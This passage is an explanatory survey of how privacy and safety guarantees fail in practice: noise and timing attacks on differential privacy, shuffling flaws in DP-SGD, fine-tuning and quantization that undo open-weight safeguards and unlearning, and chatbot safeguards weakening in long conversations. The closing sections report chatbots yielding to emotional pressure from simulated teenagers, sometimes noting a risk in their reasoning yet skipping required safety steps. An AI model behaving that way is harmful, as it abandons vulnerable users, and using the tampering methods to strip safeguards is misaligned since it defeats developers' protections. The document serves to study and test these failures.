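sure, which is 62% for ε = 0.5, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Repeated answers add up, so two answers with ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 1. Operators therefore set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering when it runs out.

The *Laplace mechanism* is the basic way to protect a count. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the program adds noise x with probability density

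(1 / 2λ) × e^(−|x| / λ), where λ = 1/ε

Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have a certain illness, including Ana, and ε is 0.5, so λ is 2. The density of the published answer at 102 is

with Ana: 0.25 × e^(−2/2) = 0.092
without Ana: 0.25 × e^(−3/2) = 0.056

The ratio is 1.65, or e^0.5, and no other answer gives a higher one.

Because the inequality covers every pair of databases and every result, a single counterexample breaks the guarantee. A broken guarantee differs from a leak of personal data, in which somebody learns something about a real person. The researchers below used test data and public datasets.

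### Noise with gaps

The proof for the Laplace mechanism lets the noise be any real number, but a computer can represent only some numbers. A textbook program picks a random U between 0 and 1, computes λ × ln(U) and chooses a sign at random. It can produce only certain values of U, and it rounds the logarithm, so some numbers the computer can represent never occur as noise. These gaps do harm because the program adds the noise to different true answers for D and D′, which puts the gaps in different places in the outputs.

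Suppose, as a simplified example, that the true count is 100 or 101 and the noise is always an even whole number. A published answer of 106 then proves that the count is 100, however large the noise is.

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found the same problem in the last digits of ordinary noise. With an ε of 1/3 and a true count of either 0 or 1, the noisy answer 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 could only come from a count of 1, and the next number the computer can represent, 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52, only from a count of 0.

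More noise does not help. At an ε of one millionth, a single answer still ruled out one of two neighboring counts almost 40% of the time. An attacker can therefore ask the same question repeatedly and use up almost none of the budget. Starting from 18,000 possible counts, the expected number of wrong ones left after 20 answers is

18,000 × 0.6^20 = 0.66

Mironov used this to rebuild a test database of 18,000 records held in PINQ, a system for differentially private queries. The attack queried how many records began with each character, then extended the prefixes it found one character at a time. It took fewer than 1,000 queries and used a total ε below one millionth. Three other systems, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT, generated noise in the same vulnerable way.

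Two obvious repairs fail. Rounding the noise before adding it leaves the last digits of the true answer visible. Generating noise that can take every representable value fails because the addition also rounds, and does so differently for different true answers. Mironov's repair, the *snapping mechanism*, rounds the sum instead:

1. Limit the true answer to a range from −B to B.
2. Add Laplace noise.
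3. Round the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ.
4. Limit the result to the same range again.

In the hospital example Λ is 2, so the published answer is always even, whether the true count is 99 or 100. Rounding adds an error of at most one patient. The guarantee weakens from an ε of 1/λ to 1/λ + 2^−49 × B/λ, an increase of less than 10^−11 when B is 10,000. The proof explicitly requires the computer to round its arithmetic and logarithms correctly.

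Rounding can also distort the calculation before the program adds noise. Mironov constructed a sum of about a billion numbers in which changing one entry by 1 changes the computed total by 129, because the program loses small entries to rounding. If the noise is calibrated for a change of 1, the real ε is 129 times the intended one.

Many newer systems use Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked the Gaussian noise generators in NumPy, PyTorch and the Go language, using a count from a public dataset of borrowers. The attacker could draw a conclusion from at least 76% of Go's answers, and those conclusions were right at least 99% of the time. Guessing at random on the rest would give an overall success rate of at least 87%, above the 73% that an ε of 1 allows. The attack on NumPy and PyTorch also required a second noise value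 from the same calculation, and the attacker could draw a conclusion from 1.7% to 92.8% of answers, depending on the settings.

### Answers that take longer

The proofs also assume that an attacker sees only the answer. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan showed in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* that this assumption fails for PINQ and Airavat, which let outsiders write their own queries. A malicious query can return zero for every record but pause if it finds, say, that John Doe has watched adult movies. The attacker can then learn this from the delay, even though the answer contains only noise.

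The researchers tried five hostile queries on an unprotected system. Four took over a second longer when the targeted person was in the database. One of these took 1.62 seconds with the person and 0.32 without.

Their repair, Fuzz, applies the idea of constant-time programming to database queries. It gives the query a fixed time to process each record and substitutes a default value if the query does not finish in that time. This cut the timing difference to less than a microsecond, but ordinary queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long.

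Fuzz still had the gaps in its noise that Mironov later found. Jin and colleagues also cite later work that found a new timing leak in Fuzz, which occurs because some processor instructions take longer for some numbers than for others.

Some libraries avoid the gaps by using whole-number noise, but generating that noise can create a timing leak. One way to generate it is to toss a simulated coin until it lands heads and count the tosses, which takes longer when the noise is larger. Someone who measures the time can estimate the noise and subtract it from the output. Jin and colleagues found this kind of leak in research code and in Google's differential privacy library, which generates noise by a different method. In both, the average running time rose linearly with the size of the noise.

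Their attack on a complete query is less convincing. The attacker saw a noisy total from Google's library and had to tell whether one person's entry was 5,000 or 0. The attack was right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and its success rose with ε, to as much as 99.65% in tests that went up to ε = 10. But an attacker without a clock, who simply picks whichever true total is closer to the published one, is right with probability

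1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2)

or 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The running time does depend on the secret noise, which breaks the proof's assumption, but these success rates don't show that it helped the attacker. Making every noise calculation take the same time slowed the query by 10.5%.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

A trained model can also reveal whose data it learned from. The standard protection is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

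1. Pick a batch of training records.
2. Compute a gradient for each record, meaning a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its output on that record.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / length of g).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and update the model.

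Clipping limits how much one record can matter, and the noise hides what remains. Picking the batch at random gives further protection, because an attacker does not know whether a record took part in a particular step. Suppose that a step has an ε of 1 for records in the batch, and that each record has a 1% chance of joining. A person's record then makes any result of that step at most

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × e = 1.017

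times as likely, which lowers ε from 1 to 0.017. Software called a privacy accountant combines all the steps into one total.

Gaps in the noise also let Jin and colleagues attack Opacus, a library for training PyTorch models with DP-SGD. Their attacker saw the noisy gradients and had to tell which of two batches had produced them. It succeeded up to 92.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best when the noise was largest. The attack worked only on specially built batches, in which every image showed the same handwritten digit except for one image of a zero. On ordinary mixed batches it did no better than guessing. After the researchers reported the problem, a fix for Opacus was proposed.

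### Independent draws and shuffled batches

The calculation with the 1% chance assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which the software makes a separate random draw for each record in every batch to decide whether to include it. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data does not fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, and some systems have to recompile the program whenever the size changes.

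With 10,000 batches, both methods give a record a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in any particular batch. But with equal batches, the other records can reveal which batch a missing record belongs in. Suppose each batch has 100 records, Ana's gradient is +1, and everyone else's is −1. The alternative database has a blank in Ana's place, which contributes 0.

| | Sum for the batch with Ana's place | Sum for every other batch |
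|---|---|---|
| With Ana's record | −98 | −100 |
| With a blank | −99 | −100 |

If σ is 0.5, the largest of 10,000 noise values is typically about 1.9. Noise that large can hide a batch 1 above the rest, but a batch 2 above will often stand out. Once the attacker has spotted the batch, the random choice no longer protects Ana. Under Poisson sampling, knowing which batches everyone else is in reveals nothing about Ana's, and including her record shifts a batch by only 1.

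Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the effect for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ at one in a million:

| σ | ε claimed, assuming Poisson sampling | Actual ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 1.96 | More than 10.994 |
| 1.3 | Less than 0.031 | More than 0.26 |

Ignoring δ, an attacker's odds can rise about sevenfold when ε is 1.96 and nearly 60,000-fold when it is 10.994. If the software never shuffled and the attacker knew the order, ε would be about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. A fixed correction factor cannot repair the claims, because shuffling is sometimes more private than Poisson sampling, with a smaller δ when ε is large enough.

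As Chua and colleagues point out, the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD openly stated that it used shuffling in practice and assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Later papers reported the Poisson figure for models trained with shuffling, often without mentioning the difference.

### Auditing shuffled training

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage directly. They ran a training process many times, with and without a target record, and had an attacker guess which runs included it. The error rates give a lower limit on the true ε:

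measured ε = ln((1 − δ − share of targets missed) / share of false alarms)

If the attacker detects half the targets with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured ε is ln(0.5 / 0.001), or 6.2, so a claimed ε of 3 must be wrong. The researchers used cautious estimates of the false-alarm and miss rates to allow for chance.

They tested 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. In about two thirds, the measured ε was substantially higher than the claimed one. One of the papers had disclosed that it shuffled, while for the other the researchers had to find this out from the code. These are the largest gaps for four of the datasets:

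| Training task | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Recognizing places in photographs (Places-365) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Recognizing objects in small images (CIFAR-10) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The audit used a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker chooses every record's gradient, which would ruin a real model. It did not extract any data from the published models. The privacy claims were still false, because differential privacy must hold even against an attacker who chooses every gradient.

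The researchers also tested weaker attackers on small models they trained themselves. One model sorted pictures of T-shirts and trousers, with a claimed ε of 1. An attacker who could insert one gradient into each batch measured an ε of about 3.5 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who controlled just the target's gradient always measured less than the claimed ε. The broken guarantee may therefore make little difference against an outsider who sees only the finished model, although a better attack could raise these figures.

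Shuffling incorrectly weakens privacy further. For a model with a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.09 when the program fully shuffled 10,000 records, 0.29 when it shuffled only within blocks of 1,000, and 1.00 when it made the batches first and then shuffled their order. They found this last mistake in 290 public code files, 2.6% of those they compared. The files were for ordinary, non-private training, but developers often add DP-SGD to such code.

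### Sampling in current software

In 2024, Chua and colleagues described Opacus as one of the few DP-SGD libraries that offered Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy included a reminder that its calculator assumed Poisson sampling, but users had to act on it themselves. Later that year, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) showed that spreading the work over many machines made Poisson sampling practical for large datasets.

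Van Dijk and Ertan (2026) write in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* that deployed versions of DP-SGD still shuffle. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale versions shuffle because it is more efficient.

Developers who keep shuffling can report a valid ε by ignoring the benefit of random batches, since shuffling never gives less privacy than a fixed order. In the example with σ = 0.5, they would report an ε of 11 instead of 1.96. The formula for Gaussian noise implies that reaching 1.96 without that benefit would require a σ of about 2.3, or four and a half times as much noise, which would probably make the model less accurate.

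Calculating the exact privacy of shuffling remains an open problem, according to *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026). The paper describes *random allocation* as the leading replacement. In its simplest form, the software assigns each record to one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the other records. Batch sizes vary a little, but developers can cap them. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) found that models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling, and that their privacy was close to that of Poisson sampling in practical settings.

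Developers can repeat the old mistake here, because random allocation also needs its own accounting. Che and Xu worked out when an accountant can safely reuse the Poisson formulas. Some accountants use Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two sets of results differ, each identified by a number called its order. For these accountants, the formulas remain valid at whole-number orders from 2 upward, provided that they are used to measure how visible a person's presence is. The formulas are not valid for accountants that track the full curve of ε and δ combinations and combine these curves across steps. Exact methods for random allocation exist, so developers do not need to borrow the Poisson figures.

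Random allocation still needs enough noise. For one pass through M batches, van Dijk and Ertan cite a proof that neither it nor shuffling can give meaningful privacy if

σ < 1 / √(2 ln M)

which is about 0.23 for 10,000 batches. Switching to Poisson sampling would not avoid the problem, since *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) extends its limits on shuffling to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors. Exceeding the threshold does not make a claim true either. The language-inference settings, with a claimed ε of 3.00 and a measured one of 12.73, used a σ of 0.73 and 781 batches per pass, for which the threshold is only 0.27.

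## Open-weight model safeguards under other training settings and lower precision

The order of the training data can affect whether a safeguard inside a language model survives, just as it can weaken a privacy guarantee. A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its output. Developers of *open-weight* models publish these numbers, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and change it. The developer can no longer filter requests or recall the model, so any protection has to be in the weights.

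Users often change open-weight models for ordinary reasons. *Fine-tuning* trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its answers to legal questions. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.

Some safeguards are supposed to prevent further training from restoring harmful abilities, but researchers found that whether they do can depend on the settings of that training. Others use *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. The knowledge is supposed to stay gone, but researchers found that this can depend on how many bits are used to store each weight.

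### RepNoise and TAR

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can stop a chatbot from refusing dangerous requests. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argued in *Representation Noising* that this is easy because ordinary safety training leaves harmful information in the model. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove that information. It makes the model worse at producing harmful text, keeps it good at harmless text, and pushes its internal activations on harmful text toward random noise.

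They tried six attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, varying the amount of harmful data and the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With or without RepNoise, the model scored 0.05 before the attacks. Afterward, it scored between 0.47 and 0.74 without RepNoise and between 0.08 and 0.13 with it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which has two stages:

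1. Training scrambles the model's internal representation of a hazardous subject.
2. The software repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked model would still do badly on that subject. It also trains on other material to keep the model useful.

The paper measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing gives 25%. One version claims resistance to hundreds of training steps, tested with up to 26 attacks. The version that later critics examined claims resistance to up to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

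### What the durability study varied

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks on the models that both groups had released. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order every time. TAR's code specified a random order, but a software library may have silently replaced it with a fixed one. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffling.

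The published results fell within the range they obtained, but the range was wide. They also varied several other settings:

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the unprotected model | The worst run of each attack exceeded 60% on the biology questions; the original paper had reported no recovery for two attacks and about 45% for the third |
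| Training software | With a widely used program, protection disappeared more consistently | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Learning-rate schedule | – | Accuracy largely recovered, with little variation between runs |
| Format of the test questions, with no further training | – | An earlier release scored above 45% instead of about 25% |
| Harmless training data only | 100 examples restored much of the harmful behavior | Accuracy largely recovered |

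The data-order test comes closest to isolating an execution condition, because the attack itself stayed the same. It also shows why a single run is weak evidence about security. An attack that works in one run in five is still a serious threat, because nobody can limit how many times attackers try once the weights are public.

Choosing the new learning-rate schedule took some understanding of TAR, so using it partly tested TAR against a better attacker. In some of the original attacks, training became unstable in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection relied on this instability, which the new schedule avoided.

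The results with harmless data are stronger evidence that neither method had removed the harmful information, because training on material that does not contain the information should not bring it back. These results also matter when there is no attacker, because a company could weaken a safeguard while adapting a model for its own work.

The comparison of training software is harder to interpret because the programs differed in more than one way. For example, RepNoise's original code trained on the questions, the answers and the meaningless padding after each answer, while the replacement trained only on the answers. The original evaluation was also flawed because 75.3% of its test questions appeared in the data used to build and attack the defense.

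Averages can hide failures like these. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that one common form of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, but only two of their 28 attacks used it. Suppose those two raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%. The average would be

(2 × 65 + 26 × 25) / 28 = 27.9%

which looks like almost complete protection.

TAR's developers asked Qi and colleagues to test a newer release. Changing the question format no longer raised the new release's score, but the model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The RepNoise paper had already warned that high learning rates could defeat its method. Qi and colleagues credit both groups with early progress and say that such safeguards may still make attacks harder.

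They mostly propose changing how developers test and describe safeguards. They recommend repeating each attack with different seeds, reporting the worst result and limiting the claim to the settings tested. Makers of safes already limit their claims in this way. One standard rating means only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

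Quantization can bring back removed knowledge without any further training, because rounding the weights can erase the small changes that unlearning makes. Rounding also left revealing gaps in the noise of privacy software.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* why unlearning changes a model's weights only slightly. Unlearning trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, but developers also want to keep it useful, so they limit the changes with a low learning rate and usually a constraint, such as continued training on other text.

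A simple form of quantization with N bits stores each weight as a multiple of a fixed step:

step = largest weight / 2^(N − 1)
stored weight = step × (weight / step, rounded to a whole number)

Here the largest weight is taken without its sign. If it is 200, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning changes one weight from 60 to 57:

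| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 60 | 57 |
| 8 bits | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| 4 bits | 50 | 50 |

The change to the weight remains at 8 bits but disappears at 4 bits, where the weight has the same value it would have had if nobody had tried to remove anything.

Some small changes survive rounding. A weight that moves from 63 to 62 crosses a rounding boundary at 4 bits, so its stored value drops from 75 to 50. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3 crosses a boundary in about 12% of cases (3/25). The quantized model therefore keeps a coarse version of the update, in which a few weights move by a full step and most keep their earlier stored values.

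### How much came back

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and on the Harry Potter books. For the four methods with a constraint, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the real text. Higher scores mean more memorization. "Gradient ascent" reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, while "negative preference" treats that text as examples of bad answers. The constraint is either further training on related text ("training") or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that related text ("predictions").

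| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference, predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The average of 83% probably overstates the recovery. It appears to use the original model at 4 bits as its baseline, and even a model never trained on the material scores above zero. On questions about the books, the original model scored 36.8 at 4 bits, and the model trained without the books scored 24.1, or 65% as much. The scores for copied text are clearer evidence of recovery, since they rose from 13 or less to at least 66 for three of the four methods.

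Unlearning survived 8-bit quantization, with scores close to those at full precision. Unlearning by gradient ascent without a constraint also survived at 4 bits, but only because it had ruined the model, which scored zero even on material it was supposed to remember. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to adjust the rounding were no better than simple rounding at preserving unlearning on the news articles.

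The effect was smaller on a benchmark about famous people. After gradient ascent, quantizing the model to 4 bits raised its score on questions about them from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 for the original model at full precision. After negative preference, quantizing raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem matters even if it affects only 4-bit models, because 4-bit quantization is widely used and reduces general performance only slightly. In their scenario, a company removes copyrighted text from an open model at the copyright owner's request, and the owner then downloads the new model and quantizes it. The company might face a legal claim even if the model passed every test at full precision.

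### Unlearning that survives rounding

Larger weight changes are the obvious repair, but they can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. On the Harry Potter passages, it lowered the 4-bit scores of the four constrained methods to between 0 and 16.4.

These gains came with drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues combined SURE with gradient ascent and further training, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision. They also found that the method was very sensitive to its settings.

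Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional weights called adapters. Concentrating the update in the adapters makes it large enough to survive 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead identifies the weights whose rounding does the most damage and trains the model so that changes to those weights have less effect.

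Developers can also check directly whether edits to the weights survive quantization. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of edited weights whose stored value changes after quantization. On a small Llama model, its method of editing selected layers produced more surviving changes than spreading small edits over the whole model.

Concentrating the update does not always help, however. *TULIP* (2026) describes a targeted method that withstood 8-bit quantization better than every other method tested but weakened at 4 bits. The paper suggests that the method's update was too localized to survive such coarse rounding.

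It can also be hard to tell whether a quantized model has forgotten something or has become worse at everything. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that quantization can change forgetting and general usefulness together, and that its effect depends on the unlearning setting. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which covers 150 unlearned models, therefore counts cases where 4-bit quantization either destroyed or restored knowledge. Several measures, including one based on overlap with the correct text, fell in many models after quantization.

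### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, rather than removing the knowledge afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stricter filter removed every document that a keyword search flagged for containing at least two suspicious terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

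The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a leading earlier method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

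10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the probable cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer, but expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

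The guarantee has other conditions too:

- The information must not reach the model by another route. Filtered models could answer questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, as it might be after a web search. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination withstood both this and fine-tuning.
- The harm has to depend on specific knowledge. Filtering seems less suited to general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts.
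- The developer must know what to exclude before training begins, so filtering cannot answer a later request to remove someone's data.

O'Brien and colleagues did not include quantization in their tampering tests. Quantization should not restore knowledge that a model never had, because rounding cannot return the weights to an earlier state that contained it. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Going from full precision to 4 bits lowered the copied-text score from 14.3 to 13.6 for their model that had never seen the Harry Potter books, and from 20.8 to 18.5 for the one that had never seen the news articles.

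### Newer tests and their gaps

Newer evaluations cover more conditions. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning and attacks in several languages. It found that current defenses added after the main phase of training mostly fail. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could show whether a safeguard fails early or weakens gradually.

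Fine-tuning is still the main focus of this research. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this focus is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations instead of its weights, which takes far fewer resources. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that some approaches to slowing down harmful training have fundamental limits that more testing would not remove.

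Developers may not be using such tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluated the safety of their models, including the risks once someone removes the safeguards.

The studies of fine-tuning and quantization also leave open whether a safeguard that survives each change separately would survive both, as when a user fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it. Zhang and colleagues did not test below 4 bits because 2-bit models performed too poorly to be useful, but better quantization methods could make such models useful. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of training steps needed to defeat a safeguard changes with model size, so the 10,000 steps measured on a model with 6.9 billion weights may not apply to one with a trillion.

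## Chatbot safeguards in long conversations

A safeguard can also weaken without any change to the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The guarantee therefore depends on conversations staying short, which is up to users.

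### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published the statement on August 26, 2025. The same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an online summary of the case, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

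OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The referrals may matter for deciding who was responsible, but they cannot show that the safeguards held throughout, because OpenAI's own example of a failure also begins with a correct referral.

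In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reported that month in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

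### Possible causes

OpenAI's 2025 statement did not explain why safety training might degrade. There are at least four possibilities:

- Safety training may consist mostly of short exchanges, so the model gets little practice at following the same rules after hundreds of messages.
- Instructions from the start of a conversation may lose influence as more text follows them.
- The model may adapt to the user. If someone keeps rejecting a suggestion, it may stop making it.
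- The danger may be visible only across many messages, each of which looks harmless.

Safety instructions could lose influence as a conversation grows. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. If all tokens counted equally, 200 tokens of safety instructions would get 10% of the weight in a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 0.4% in one of 50,000. Trained models give some text far more than an equal share, so the loss may be smaller, but a longer conversation still contains more text that competes with the instructions.

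The best evidence for this comes from AI agents. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So too little practice on long runs was probably part of the problem. But OpenAI gave no figures, and an agent that works alone faces different pressures from a chatbot talking to someone in distress.

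### Warning signs spread over 21 messages

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests more directly whether chatbots miss danger that builds up across messages. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each one, a scripted user sends 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend.

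The user also mentions five warning signs in passing. In one of the depression scenarios, these are withdrawing from others, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. The researchers either put all five in message 21 or spread them over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided how strong the reply to message 21 should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

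| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs together | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

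Both versions of the conversation have the same number of messages, so length alone cannot explain the drop. The support workers' expectations barely changed either. Only one would have accepted a weaker reply when the signs were spread out, and only in one scenario.

The drop may still overstate how often the models missed the problem. The researchers scored only the reply to message 21, so a model that suggested seeing a doctor after message 16 but did not repeat the suggestion would count as a failure. Spreading the signs out also puts most of them further back in the conversation, so the models may have failed to recall the early ones or failed to connect the signs. The researchers tested the models without a system prompt or the extra protections that companies add to their apps.

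Peart and colleagues suggest that the two Claude models may have done better because of their developer's guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user or developer asked for. The researchers propose testing this by giving one model two different system prompts.

### Users who push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to resistance. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, each lasting up to 20 exchanges. Twelve clinicians contributed to the scenarios and scoring criteria. When a chatbot refused a request, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one copy the teenager accepted the refusal, and in another they used emotional pressure to keep asking.

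The researchers also ran every scenario with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put teen safety first. This table shows how many percentage points pushback added to the failure rate:

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
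| Giving medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a medical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The copies share the same history up to the refusal, so the increase comes from what the teenager did next. Part of it may come from repeated asking giving the chatbot more chances to make a mistake, rather than from the chatbot giving in. Those extra chances would raise the failure rate even if each answer were as safe as the one before.

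Some chatbots save the reasoning they write before a reply, which gives more direct evidence that they adapt. In 6% of the cases examined, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but decided to skip or delay a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. An automated judge marked 68% of those replies as failures, compared with 14% when the reasoning identified the risk and included every required step. Easier cases may explain some of that difference, and saved reasoning can omit part of what influenced a reply.

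The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Many problems were present from the start. In 30% of opening messages containing a warning sign, the chatbot's reasoning mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk. The chatbot could not have forgotten earlier context in these cases, because there was none.

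*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pressure on three models, using 50 simulated patients. Some patients followed a fixed script, starting with everyday worries and gradually demanding more. Others looked for weaknesses in each reply and pressed on them. Each conversation ended after 20 turns, or earlier if the model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would definitely be fine.

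| Type of patient | Conversations with a violation | Average turn of the first violation |
|---|---|---|
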